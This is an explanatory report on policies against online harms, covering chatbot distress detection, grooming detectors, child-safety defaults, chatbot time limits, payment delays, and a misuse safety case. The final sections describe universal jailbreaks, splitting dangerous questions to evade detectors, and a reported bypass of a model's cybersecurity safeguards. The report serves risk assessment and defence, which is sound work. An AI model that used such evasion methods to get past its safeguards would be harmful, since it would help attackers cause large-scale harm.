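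### Chatbots and users in distress

A chatbot provider can respond to danger by changing the chatbot's next answer, often without alerting anyone. False alarms then matter much less.

The earlier estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). If a detector caught 90% of those users and wrongly flagged 1% of the others, about one flag in eight would be correct. With 800 million weekly users, roughly eight million people a week would get a helpline number they didn't need. That might annoy them, but it would be far less harmful than eight million mistaken calls to the police.

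The same post reports how often two versions of GPT-5 met OpenAI's standards in difficult test conversations:

| Subject | August 2025 version | October 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 27% | 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50% | 97% |

OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to cause failures, so the failure rate in everyday use should be lower. It also asked clinicians to compare the new model with GPT-4o, and they found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers from the new model. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so a score of 91% depends partly on whose judgement OpenAI adopted.

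In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI admitted that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations and that its classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious a message was, which let harmful answers through. By October, it was reporting more than 95% reliability in a test of long, difficult conversations.

Users can also reveal different parts of a plan in different conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT keeps for a limited time and uses only when there is a serious concern. For example, a question about medicine doses might get a more cautious answer if the user had talked about suicide the day before.

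OpenAI reported that its latest changes had improved safe responses by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 16% in those about harming others. The score in October was already above 95% and couldn't have risen by half, so this test must have been different. OpenAI didn't publish the scores before and after the changes, so the remaining failure rate is unknown. The summaries averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some probably contained mistakes that could affect later conversations.

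OpenAI adds human review for more serious cases. Its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that automated systems flag accounts or conversations, and trained staff then examine the context. The staff can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for deeper investigation. OpenAI contacts the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to other people.

OpenAI may alert parents who have linked their account to their teenager's if the system and human reviewers detect signs of acute distress. Parents can't read the conversations and receive only the information they need to keep the teenager safe. They would get no alert if the teenager used a separate, unlinked account, and an alert could make things worse if the parent is causing the distress.

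OpenAI ran or commissioned all these tests and gave no figures on how often parental alerts are wrong or fail to arrive. Outside researchers could test the alerts by linking a parent's account to a fictional teenager's and sending messages that show distress. That would reveal missed cases, but only OpenAI can count the false alarms among real families.

### Privacy and encrypted messages

The objection to this monitoring is that it exposes many innocent people to find a few offenders. In the example with 10,089 flags, software scans a million conversations, and strangers read 9,999 harmless ones. People may also stop confiding in a chatbot if they think a parent or police officer could find out. In August 2025, OpenAI said it wasn't referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

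A detector on a platform's servers can't read end-to-end encrypted messages, so Vogt and colleagues consider putting it on the user's phone, where the messages are readable. Their smallest model took up 25 megabytes and needed about 1.9 seconds to classify a set of messages on a phone. In a test where about one excerpt in nine came from a grooming chat, its precision was 69%, compared with 82% for their fastest detector. Both figures would be far lower with a smaller, more realistic share of grooming chats.

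How private this is depends on who gets the alert. If the phone warns only the child, nobody else learns what the messages contain, but the child has to decide what to do. If it alerts the parents, they may panic over a false alarm and accuse someone innocent. If it alerts the company, the messages are no longer only between the sender and the recipient. A company or government could also change the software to look for other things, such as political speech.

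Vogt and colleagues also warn that a child might take the absence of a warning as proof that a stranger is safe. They recommend against releasing a service's detector separately, because a groomer with a copy could test messages on it and reword any that set it off. Roblox has nevertheless released Sentinel's software to help other platforms protect children, though an offender would presumably also need Roblox's collections of examples to reproduce Sentinel's scores.

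*Enhancing Privacy in the Early Detection of Sexual Predators Through Federated Learning* (2025) addresses the privacy of the people whose chats train the detector. In federated learning, each device trains a copy of the detector on its own messages and sends back only the changes to the model. The paper combines this with differential privacy, which adds random noise so that the finished model reveals little about any one person. These methods don't settle who should be told when the detector flags a conversation.

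### Campaigns spread over many accounts

Some campaigns look harmless in every individual conversation. Suppose a gang uses 5,000 accounts to send "Hi Anna, are we still on for lunch?" to 20 strangers each. Anyone reading one of these chats would think a polite person had texted the wrong number, but a platform that compared accounts would find the same message sent 100,000 times.

If the gang uses AI to word each message differently, the platform can compare details such as payment cards, sign-up times and linked websites. Suppose 1% of new accounts normally attract a complaint in their first week. About ten of every 1,000 unrelated accounts should then attract one. If 60 of 1,000 accounts that share a payment method do, the excess is almost certainly not due to chance, even though the other 940 have done nothing visibly wrong.

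But some members of the group may be innocent. For example, banning everyone connected to the resellers that helped companies copy Anthropic's models would punish the resellers' ordinary customers too. Linking accounts also weakens the privacy of people who keep separate accounts for good reasons.

Comparing conversations within a single account can also help if an offender contacts many people. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to a groomer, and a pattern of questions is three times as likely in a groomer's chats as in anyone else's. One chat with that pattern raises the probability that the account belongs to a groomer from 0.01% to only 0.03%. Eight such chats would raise it to about 40% if each were independent evidence. They wouldn't be fully independent, because some harmless people ask everyone the same questions, but the pattern might justify a closer look at the account. Like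 a ban, this comparison can't protect the first child an offender contacts.

Companies can learn more by sharing information, because each sees only part of a campaign. In the Fish Food case, OpenAI could see one user requesting the tweets, while X could see several accounts posting them. The investigation in Poipet began with a tip from WhatsApp.

Roblox is a founding member of Lantern, a programme through which technology companies share signals about accounts that break their child-safety rules. That could help when a groomer meets a child in a game and then moves to another app. Even an encrypted service can act on such a signal without reading any messages.

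## Can limits on contact, time and payments protect the person targeted?

A limit on the victim's side doesn't require identifying anybody, whereas monitoring has to pick out the harmful conversation from a great many harmless ones. If a bank lets a customer send at most £1,000 a day, a fraudster can't take more than that from the customer in a day, however convincing the story and however many accounts the fraudster owns.

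A cap on the victim's side can restrict who may message a child, how long someone spends with a chatbot or how quickly money leaves an account. In the notation used at the start, this lowers H(1), the harm from contacting one person, whereas a cap on the sender lowers N, the number of people contacted.

### Blocking strangers by default

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, sets out the default settings it wants for children's accounts, which apply unless someone changes them, in *Protective defaults for social media platforms* (2026). Adults and other users who aren't connected to a child shouldn't be able to send the child direct messages. On services without friends or followers, the child should have to accept a message before seeing it. The service also shouldn't suggest new friends to children, suggest children to other people, or display a child's connections or location.

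The rule about suggestions matters because the message block covers only people the child isn't connected to. Once a child accepts a suggested stranger as a connection, the block no longer stops that stranger's messages.

A block on adult strangers contacting children doesn't get weaker when accounts are cheap, as a cap on the sender does, because an adult with 1,000 accounts is a stranger to the child on every one of them. The block does depend on age checks, because the platform has to know which users are children.

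Most children seem to leave protective defaults on. Ofcom tested this with 3,201 adults and 5,717 children aged 13 to 17, who scrolled through a mock social media feed and got a prompt to review their settings. About three-quarters reviewed them, and 92% of those kept every protection. That percentage was the same for adults, older teenagers and younger teenagers. Extra warnings about the risks made no measurable difference, but so few people changed anything that the trial could easily have missed a small effect.

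The mock platform had no messaging and no real friends, so participants gained nothing by turning off a protection, whereas a teenager who wants more followers has a reason to do so. In an earlier Ofcom trial, almost a third of children later opted out of a default that hid harmful content. Many children also didn't understand the settings. Among 13- to 15-year-olds who changed nothing, only 47% understood what the settings did.

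Even if few children opt out of the default, an offender who tries many children can still reach some. Only about 2% of the children in the trial changed a messaging setting. At that rate, an adult who tried to message 270 children would get through to about five. The default would protect the other 265, a large benefit, but the five might be the children who are keenest to meet new people.

### What testers found on Instagram and Snapchat

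Instagram announced in 2021 that adults would no longer be able to message teenagers who didn't follow them. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta employee, tested this restriction in March 2025 using accounts posing as adults and teenagers. Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025) reports that the adult account could start a conversation with a teenager who didn't follow it.

Meta had fixed this by June and July, when academic researchers joined the testing. But the testers saw no sign that it had closed the conversations that should never have started. Instagram also kept recommending adult strangers, including some in other countries, to the teenage accounts. Once a teenager followed one of these adults, the adult could message them.

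The team tested 47 safety features and judged that eight fully worked. Of the 24 meant to prevent unwanted contact or bullying, five fully worked. Fairplay and the other campaign groups behind the report want stricter laws, so they had a reason to mark harshly, although the testers kept screen recordings. The team did not estimate how often adults exploit these gaps.

Meta called the report misleading and speculative, according to The Independent's *Instagram's 'deliberate design choices' make it unsafe for teens despite Meta promises*. The company said teenagers with the new protections had experienced less unwanted contact, but it gave no figures in its reply.

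In June 2026, researchers at New York University and Northeastern University published a wider audit of child safety features on Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. They counted a feature as successful only if it worked as the company described and a child could realistically find and use it. Of the 86 features, 35 succeeded, according to Northeastern University's *Most social media child safety features fail the test, Northeastern research finds*.

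Instagram's block on adults starting conversations passed this time, but a teenager could still message an adult they didn't follow, and the adult could then reply freely. Duffy reports in *More than half of social media child safety features aren’t working* that Meta said the feature was working as intended, because a teenager who writes first wants to connect. That is reasonable for a teenager who writes to a favourite musician, but it also means an offender can post videos that appeal to children and wait for one to write.

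Snapchat did worse, because an adult account could find a teenager by username, send a friend request and write messages. If the teenager accepted the request, all the earlier messages appeared, with no warning. *The New York Times* found the same thing nearly a month after the researchers had told Snap, which owns Snapchat, according to The Star's *Many child safety features on social apps don't work, report finds* (2026). Snap replied that the researchers had deliberately tried to get around its protections, and that typical users don't do this. But a groomer would try to get around them too. Snap also said it warns teenagers when someone outside their network tries to contact them.

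In Britain, Snapchat accounted for 40% of the recorded offences of sexual communication with a child in which police identified the platform, according to an NSPCC analysis. In May 2026, Snap promised to adopt all of Ofcom's recommended defaults. Ofcom expected the work to be complete by the end of the summer, according to its *Tech firms' responses to our call for action to protect children* (2026).

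In November, Snap began switching off its "Find Friends" feature by default for British children. Reuters reported in *Snapchat starts disabling friend-finder feature for UK children, regulator says* (2026) that age checks should follow by the end of the year. Meta has not agreed to stop suggesting new contacts to children, though it is developing a setting for teenagers' connection lists. Roblox now lets children chat only with trusted friends and users of a similar age.

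Britain plans to go further in spring 2027. The UK government's *Fact sheet* (2026) says the government will ban under-16s from social media and restrict strangers' contact with them on other services, including games. For 16- and 17-year-olds, contact from strangers will be off by default.

None of these tests measured grooming itself. Ofcom or outside researchers could do so by comparing reports from British children before and after Snapchat's change with reports from a country where Snapchat left the feature on.

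Even a perfect block on strangers wouldn't stop offenders the child already knows, and many people who commit sextortion know their victims. It would also do little once the child has accepted the offender as a friend.

### Limits on time with a chatbot

Blocking strangers doesn't help when a chatbot harms its own user, so lawmakers have turned to limiting how long people use chatbots. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) found that children are more likely than adults to use chatbots, and that both groups turn to them for companionship.

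*CA SB243*, California's law on companion chatbots, took effect in January 2026. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them to take a break at least every three hours during a continuing conversation. The reminder doesn't end the conversation. A teenager who chats for two hours before school and two and a half hours after it might never see one.

China's draft rules for human-like AI, from December 2025, were stricter. Companies would have to ask users to take a break after two hours of continuous use (SiliconANGLE, 2025). They would also have to remind users that they were talking to an AI at login and every two hours, or sooner if users showed signs of overdependence (Insurance Journal, *China Issues Draft Rules to Govern Use of Human-Like AI Systems*, 2025).

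The final rules took effect on 15 July 2026. They require measures against addiction and extra protection for minors and elderly users (Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, 2026). The rules cover services that offer continuing emotional interaction, but not customer-service bots.

Britain intends to make breaks compulsory for under-18s. An expert panel will recommend how frequent and how long the breaks should be, according to the 5Rights Foundation's *UK moves to tackle addictive features*.

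A reminder that users can dismiss may do very little. Instagram, TikTok and YouTube remind teenagers to take breaks but let them snooze the reminders. When a teenager's YouTube account reached a 60-minute limit on short videos, the app offered an option to ignore the limit for the rest of the day. In the 2026 audit, only one in three tools meant to curb compulsive use succeeded. YouTube and Meta pointed out that teenagers can't dismiss limits their parents have set.

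Character.AI, the company that Megan Garcia sued over her son's death, briefly imposed a firm cap on how long under-18s could chat. In October 2025 it announced that they would lose open-ended chat with its characters by 25 November, though they could still use the characters in other ways, such as making stories and videos. Until then they could chat for two hours a day, and the company planned to reduce that allowance over the following weeks. Because the cap was a step towards removing the feature, it provides little evidence about whether two hours a day is safe.

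The European Commission is trying to regulate the design of chatbots instead. A proposal from September 2026 would make companies avoid features that simulate relationships in ways likely to make children emotionally dependent (Roeingh, 2026, *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*). Roeingh asks how a company could test for a harm that may appear only after months of use. A time limit is much easier to check, which may be part of its appeal.

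### Does less time mean less harm?

The largest relevant trial comes from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations.

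Because people were assigned to these groups at random, differences between the groups are good evidence of cause and effect. People who had personal conversations ended up slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything, but tended to be less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. At first, the voice versions seemed to leave people less lonely and dependent than text did, but that advantage shrank among heavy users.

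In the result most relevant to a time limit, people who chose to spend more time with ChatGPT were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. Because time spent wasn't randomised, heavy use may have caused this, or lonely people may use chatbots more. The researchers adjusted for loneliness at the start, which helps but can't rule out other differences, such as losing a job in the second week.

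The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't show whether four weeks of ChatGPT made people lonelier overall. Its participants were adults, while most time limits are for children. A trial that randomly assigned people to either a 30-minute daily limit or no limit would answer the question much better.

A time rule also has to reduce the time people spend. The best evidence on this comes from video games in China. In November 2019, China limited under-18s to 90 minutes of play a day, or three hours on public holidays. Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023), in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry*, analysed more than 7 billion hours of play from before and after the change.

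The researchers found no fall in heavy play. An account was 1.14 times as likely to be played heavily in a given week after the rule as before it, but they had decided in advance to treat anything less than a doubling as too small to matter.

The data didn't include players' ages, so they mix children with adults, whom the rule didn't affect. If children were a small share of heavy players, their play could have fallen sharply without changing the total much. The data also covered 2.4 billion player profiles, far more than China's population, so many people must have had more than one. Someone could therefore spread long hours over different games. The study ended in January 2020, before China cut the allowance in 2021 to one hour on Fridays, weekends and public holidays.

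The study is decent evidence that the 2019 rule didn't transform gaming in China, but weak evidence that it failed to reduce children's play. A limit on chatbot use would have similar loopholes, because a teenager who reaches the limit on one chatbot can open another or borrow a parent's account.

A time cap does not prevent a dangerous reply early in a conversation. Under a two-hour limit, a chatbot could still explain a suicide method to a suicidal teenager who asks in the first minute.

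A cap could help more with problems that build up slowly, such as delusions or dependence. But a daily cap doesn't necessarily shorten the long conversations in which a chatbot's safeguards can weaken. Someone who chats for an hour a day in the same thread will have a 30-hour conversation after a month. A company would have to limit the length of a thread or start a new thread to address that problem directly, and the chatbot's memory could still carry a false belief from one thread to the next.

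### Slowing a payment

Banks can cap how much a customer sends in a day. They can also impose a cooling-off period, such as a wait of several hours before a customer can pay someone new or use a higher limit. They can also hold a payment that looks suspicious.

A daily cap splits one large loss into several smaller ones, and each gap between payments is a chance for someone to notice the fraud. Suppose a fraudster persuades a victim to hand over £40,000 of savings. Without a cap, the money goes in one transfer. With a cap of £5,000 a day, it takes eight. If something stops the fraud with probability p in each gap, the expected loss is

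£5,000 × (1 − (1 − p)⁸) / p.

The next table uses invented values of p.

| Chance of stopping the fraud in each gap | Expected loss | Chance of losing all £40,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | £40,000 | 100% |
| 5% | £33,700 | 70% |
| 20% | £20,800 | 21% |
| 50% | £10,000 | 1% |

The cap saves money only if the victim has second thoughts in the extra time, or a relative or the bank steps in. A lower cap creates more chances for this to happen. With a cap of £1,000 a day and a 20% chance that the scam is stopped between one payment and the next, the expected loss would be only £5,000.

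In the Singapore fraud described earlier, the finance director became suspicious when asked for a second payment. At Arup, the employee made 15 transfers before checking with head office. A one-day hold on the first transfer might have allowed time for that check, but companies that regularly make large payments would probably object to such a hold.

Delays work best against frauds that depend on panic. Someone posing as a bank's security team needs the victim to move the money before the victim calls the real bank. In romance-baiting, the victim has known the "friend" for weeks, may have seen fake profits and is happy to wait another day. Fraudsters also coach victims to lie if the bank asks what a payment is for. In such cases, the chance that each delay stops the fraud could be close to zero.

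### What happened to losses in Britain and Singapore?

Before 30 October 2024, British banks had to complete most payments by the end of the next business day, even if they suspected a scam. A bank with reasonable grounds to suspect fraud can now delay a payment until the end of the fourth business day after the customer's order. It must tell the customer about the delay and pay any resulting interest or charges.

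Singapore has used several kinds of limit. In 2022, after a wave of phishing against customers of the bank OCBC, the country's banks began making customers wait at least 12 hours to activate a new security token, the app feature that approves payments. Since July 2025, police have been able to order banks to restrict the account of someone who seems about to pay a scammer and won't listen to warnings. In October 2025, major banks began holding or rejecting transfers that would take more than half the money out of an account within a day, if the account held at least S$50,000.

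The table gives losses reported by UK Finance, the British banks' trade body, and by Singapore's police. The British figures cover only frauds in which victims sent the money themselves, while Singapore's cover all scams, so the two columns aren't comparable.

| Period | Britain | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | £583 million | S$632 million |
| 2022 | £485 million | S$661 million |
| 2023 | £460 million | S$652 million |
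| 2024 | £451 million | S$1.1 billion |
| First half of 2025 | £258 million | S$456 million |

British losses had been falling for years before banks got the power to delay payments. In the first half of 2025, the first full half-year with the new power, losses were 12% higher than a year earlier. They might have risen even more without the delays, so the increase doesn't show that delays failed.

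The British figures are especially hard to interpret because national totals combine the effects of the new power with those of another policy. On 7 October 2024, three weeks before the new power, banks had to start refunding most victims of this kind of fraud, up to £85,000 per claim. The victim's bank and the bank that received the money split the cost, which gave both a strong reason to stop suspicious payments. The prospect of a refund may also have made victims more likely to report the fraud.

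Singapore's losses barely changed after the 2022 rules and then rose by about 70% in 2024. A few very large cases account for part of that rise, including one theft of about S$125 million in cryptocurrency. Losses in the first half of 2025 were 13% lower than a year earlier, but neither the new police power nor the banks' holds on large withdrawals can explain the fall, because both began later.

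Some fraud may have moved to other kinds of payment. In Britain, losses from criminals using stolen card details to shop remotely rose by roughly £40 million (11%) in 2024, to about £400 million, while losses from payments victims made themselves fell by only £9 million. UK Finance thinks criminals were increasingly tricking people into giving up the one-time passcodes that approve card purchases. Most of this happened before banks could use the longer delays, so if it was a response at all, it was more likely a response to earlier checks on transfers.

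In Singapore, cryptocurrency's share of scam losses rose from about 7% in 2023 to about 24% in 2024. The rise is consistent with a move away from banks, but the S$125 million theft accounts for almost half of the 2024 cryptocurrency losses. A bank can still delay a transfer to a cryptocurrency exchange, but it can't stop the victim from sending coins they already own.

A bank could get better evidence by randomly delaying some of the borderline payments it would normally let through. It could then compare how many customers in each group later reported fraud, and check whether customers whose payments it delayed lost money by card or cryptocurrency instead.

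### What these limits cost honest users

Delays affect many legitimate payments because fraud is rare. Suppose 40 payments in a million are fraudulent, and a bank delays half of those and one in 1,000 of the rest. It would delay 20 fraudulent payments and about 1,000 legitimate ones, or about 50 legitimate payments for each fraudulent one. Most customers making legitimate payments would lose little by waiting, but some might miss a deadline to buy a house or be unable to pay a builder on time. Banks can reduce this harm by letting customers arrange large payments in advance, although a patient fraudster could tell a victim to do the same.

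Limits on online contact and chatbot use can isolate young people who rely on either for help. A gay teenager in a hostile town, or one with a rare illness, may find support only among strangers online. Some young people turn to a chatbot for advice after an online sexual interaction.

In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) argues against blanket bans on these grounds and prefers parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. Parental controls would work less well for children whose parents are uninvolved or abusive. A possible compromise is a protective default that older teenagers can change. In Ofcom's survey, 72% of 16- and 17-year-olds supported protective defaults, compared with 64% who supported settings that under-18s couldn't turn off.

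Adults have a stronger claim to make their own mistakes. Singapore's police can restrict the account of a competent adult who insists that a payment is genuine. This is meant to be a last resort, and an order lasts up to 30 days at first, though the police can extend it. The argument for this is that the victim is deciding on the basis of lies and may lose everything. But the police will sometimes be wrong and stop someone from spending their own money on a real investment or partner.

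People can avoid some of this conflict by setting their own limits while they are calm. Singapore's main banks let customers lock part of their savings so that nobody can transfer the money online. Unlocking it takes an extra step, such as visiting a branch or a cash machine. Customers choose this restriction themselves, but those who most need it may never think to turn it on.

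## How do bans and delays affect an attack that needs many requests?

Limits on the victim's side work when an offender has to go through a particular person or bank account, but they do little against a single attack that could harm thousands of people at once. A novice planning such an attack might need an AI assistant's help dozens of times over weeks or months. As with a single-interaction harm, one success would do serious harm, but the attacker still has to make many requests to the AI, rather than contact many people. If each request takes long enough, the attacker may give up.

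*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to estimate how much such delays help. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. The one in this paper concerns an imaginary company whose assistant, without safeguards, could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The paper defines a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend, and it doesn't specify the type of attack.

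The company trains its assistant to refuse dangerous requests, runs classifiers on requests and answers, checks identities, and bans accounts that keep making suspicious requests. A patient attacker may eventually get past all these safeguards, so the researchers ask how long that takes.

### From lost time to lower risk

The calculation starts with how long attackers persist before giving up. Experts estimate this distribution, f(t), along with the number of attempts a year, a, and the damage from a successful one, D. They also estimate p(t), the chance that someone who invests t days will succeed. The expected harm per year is then

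R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

The integral averages the chance of success over all attackers, including those who quit early.

The chance of success depends on the help available. It is p_none with no assistant, p_pre with an unguarded assistant and p_post with a guarded one. The "uplift" is the risk with the guarded assistant minus the risk with no assistant.

To get p_post, Clymer and colleagues suppose that an attacker makes Q requests a day to an unguarded assistant, so r requests take r/Q days. Refusals and bans add E(r) days. Then

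p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q).

With safeguards, the attacker takes E(r) days longer to reach any given chance of success, and some attackers quit before they get there.

The paper's formula for the risk with no assistant seems to contain a misprint, because it has p_pre where the definitions require p_none. Taken literally, the formula would make the uplift equal the guarded risk minus the unguarded risk. That difference can't be positive if safeguards only slow people down, so every assistant would pass.

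### Sixty requests or two

An invented example shows why the number of requests matters. Suppose attackers persist for 30 days on average, and the share who persist for at least t days is exp(−t/30). They make two requests a day, safeguards add a delay of one day per request, and they succeed once they have all the answers.

| | Attack needing 60 requests | Attack needing 2 requests |
|---|---|---|
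| Time without safeguards | 30 days | 1 day |
| Attackers who persist that long | 37% | 97% |
| Time with safeguards | 90 days | 3 days |
| Attackers who persist that long | 5% | 90% |

A one-day delay after each request triples the length of both attacks, adding two days to the two-request attack and 60 days to the 60-request attack. Each delay makes about 3% of the remaining attackers give up, so the delays stop 6% of the people who would have finished the shorter attack and 86% of those who would have finished the longer one.

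Suppose people attempt the longer attack ten times a year, and that it would take 120 days without AI. We would expect about 0.2 successes a year with no assistant, 3.7 with an unguarded one and 0.5 with a guarded one. Safeguards would therefore remove about nine-tenths of the uplift, meaning the risk that the assistant adds.

Delay works less well if some attackers are much more determined than others. Suppose one attacker in ten lasts 300 days on average, and the rest still last 30 days. Lengthening the attack would then reduce the share who finish it from 42% to 12%, and most of those who finished the longer attack would come from the determined tenth.

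### Where the delay comes from

The company estimates E(r) by paying a "red team" to attack its safeguards. The testers try to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and graders compare each answer with what an unguarded assistant would give. The company can then plot the number of requests each tester fulfils against the time spent.

Constant bans would interrupt the testers' work, so the main test doesn't enforce them. Testers instead learn when they would have lost an account, and each loss adds time to their score. A separate team measures how long it takes to get past the identity check again, and experts account for illegal methods that testers can't use.

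How much a ban delays an attacker depends on how long it takes to replace an account. In the invented example, suppose the only safeguard is a ban after every ten requests. An attacker who needs 60 requests has to replace five accounts. If each replacement takes three days, the bans add 15 days, so the attack takes 45 days and the share of attackers who persist falls from 37% to 22%. If the attacker can buy a new account in ten minutes, the bans add less than an hour. An attacker who needs two requests finishes before the first ban.

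The calculation counts only lost time, so it leaves out one benefit of bans. The imaginary company that Clymer and colleagues describe reports the worst cases to the authorities, and an arrest would end an attempt rather than delay it.

Refusals also slow an attacker down, unless the attacker finds a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past the safeguards on almost any question in a field. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public challenge to get a guarded model to answer eight harmful questions. Of the 339 people who got past the safeguards on the first question, only four got past them on all eight. Those four needed an estimated 50 hours on average, and each spent at least three of those hours on the last question alone.

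Fifty hours of work is about six days at eight hours a day. If the jailbreak then worked on everything without further effort, the 60-request attack would take 36 days instead of 30, and 30% of attackers would finish instead of 37%. If each request still took three hours of extra work, the attack would take about 59 days and 14% would finish.

A single six-day delay would discourage about a fifth of attackers, whether they needed 60 requests or two. Safeguards burden the longer attack more only if they add time to every request. Anthropic has since proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks that accounts for how many different tasks a technique works on, partly because an attack with several steps may need help with all of them.

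The 50-hour figure comes from skilled participants who succeeded against an earlier version of Anthropic's classifiers, so it isn't an estimate for novices using today's assistants. The answers they obtained also tended to contain less detail than an unguarded model's, so a real attacker might have needed more attempts.

### How quickly must a company respond?

Safeguards that worked at launch can fail later, when far more people are looking for ways around them. Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical company keeps testing its safeguards and promises to act within a month if the risk is on track to exceed its limit. It can fix the weakness or, in an extreme case, restrict access to the assistant.

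The researchers simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly made the safeguards useless. Both new attackers and those already partway through then worked at the faster, unguarded pace. In their example, the risk took three months to pass the company's limit, so a one-month response was fast enough. They call the one-month figure arbitrary and say it would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days.

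The next table uses the invented 60-request attack again. It assumes that the attacker starts on the day the jailbreak appears and goes back to losing a day per request once the company fixes the jailbreak.

| Time until the fix | Time to finish the attack | Attackers who persist that long |
|---|---|---|
| No jailbreak | 90 days | 5% |
| 10 days | 70 days | 10% |
| 20 days | 50 days | 19% |
| 30 days | 30 days | 37% |

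A fix that takes a month is too slow here, because the attacker has all 60 answers by then. An attacker already halfway through would need only 15 more days. For the two-request attack, even a fix on the second day would come too late.

The table also assumes that attackers can't use more than two answers a day, which makes sense if each question depends on how the previous step went. But if an attacker could collect all 60 answers in one afternoon and use them later, the jailbreak would need to work only for that afternoon. Anthropic acknowledges that somebody might get a useful plan quickly and carry it out over a longer period without AI. It thinks ongoing advice would help a novice far more, but says it can't be confident about how likely the quicker route is.

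In the same 2025 report, Anthropic said it could often fix a jailbreak within one to ten days by adjusting its classifiers, but that a more fundamental weakness might take weeks or months to fix. It expected effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on at most one day in every five to ten. If attackers in the invented example could use every such day, between 8% and 12% would finish, compared with 5% with no jailbreaks.

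Quick fixes can also block harmless requests. When Anthropic trained a classifier on variations of earlier jailbreaks, the success rate of later jailbreaks fell from 11% to 0.53%, but the false alarm rate on one set of harmless science questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

A company can cut off access much faster than it can repair its safeguards. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched its model Fable 5, the US government ordered the company to stop foreign nationals from using it. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of the model's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

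Access returned on 1 July, 19 days later, with a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. The 19 days included negotiations with the government, so they don't show how long the repair itself took. Anthropic also said weaker models could do everything the technique had revealed, so the episode didn't test its response to a universal jailbreak.

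### How far to trust the estimate

Clymer and colleagues say their safety case is difficult to make when a few requests are enough to cause significant harm, and they leave fast attacks as an open problem. Their definition of an attempt covers only people who spend more than two weeks on it, so it already excludes many fast attacks. Anthropic likewise says its protection is weaker when an attacker needs relatively little guidance.

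For these attacks, a company or government may have to rely on other defences. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, helped write the safety case, and its summary, *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, gives the example of hardening critical infrastructure against cyberattacks. Hardening lowers the damage or the chance of success in the formula, however few requests the attacker makes.

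Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. They think an uncertain estimate is generally better than none, but warn that very cautious assumptions could lead to false alarms and burden companies needlessly. Anthropic makes a similar argument about persistent attackers in its report but doesn't try to calculate the risk, saying there are no solid real-world statistics to base a figure on. No company seems to have published a risk estimate based on Clymer and colleagues' formula.

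The formula is probably more useful for comparing safeguards than for declaring an assistant safe. The number of attempts and the damage from each success cancel out when a company calculates the proportion of risk a safeguard removes, but the company needs both to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Both assessments also depend on how long attackers persist, which is hard to estimate because few would-be attackers are available to study.

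Clymer and colleagues also hold the number of attempts fixed, which could make safeguards look better than they are, because an assistant that makes an attack seem feasible might encourage more people to try. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) presents nine risk models in which AI can also change the number of attackers and how often they attack. If the guarded assistant doubled the number of attempts in the invented example, it would lead to about one success a year instead of 0.5.

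Another assumption is that attackers ask a guarded assistant the same questions, in the same order, as they would ask an unguarded one. They might instead split a dangerous question into several that look harmless. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation* (2025) tested this approach and found that it drew useful help from AI models and easily evaded existing detectors. An attacker who does this might lose little time to refusals or bans, though splitting up the questions takes some effort.

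Attackers can also switch to another assistant. Timm, Struppek and colleagues found in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that the cost of getting past safeguards varied more than a hundredfold between leading models. If a poorly guarded model gives equally good help, a better-guarded one adds little risk, so banning attackers from it does little to protect the public.

Company reports on bans don't yet show how much time attackers lose. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and found attackers using AI in the later, more complex stages of their operations. This suggests that some want help with more than one step, as the safety case assumes. To estimate the delay, a company could record how many requests users made before they were banned and, when it recognised a returning user, how long they had been gone.
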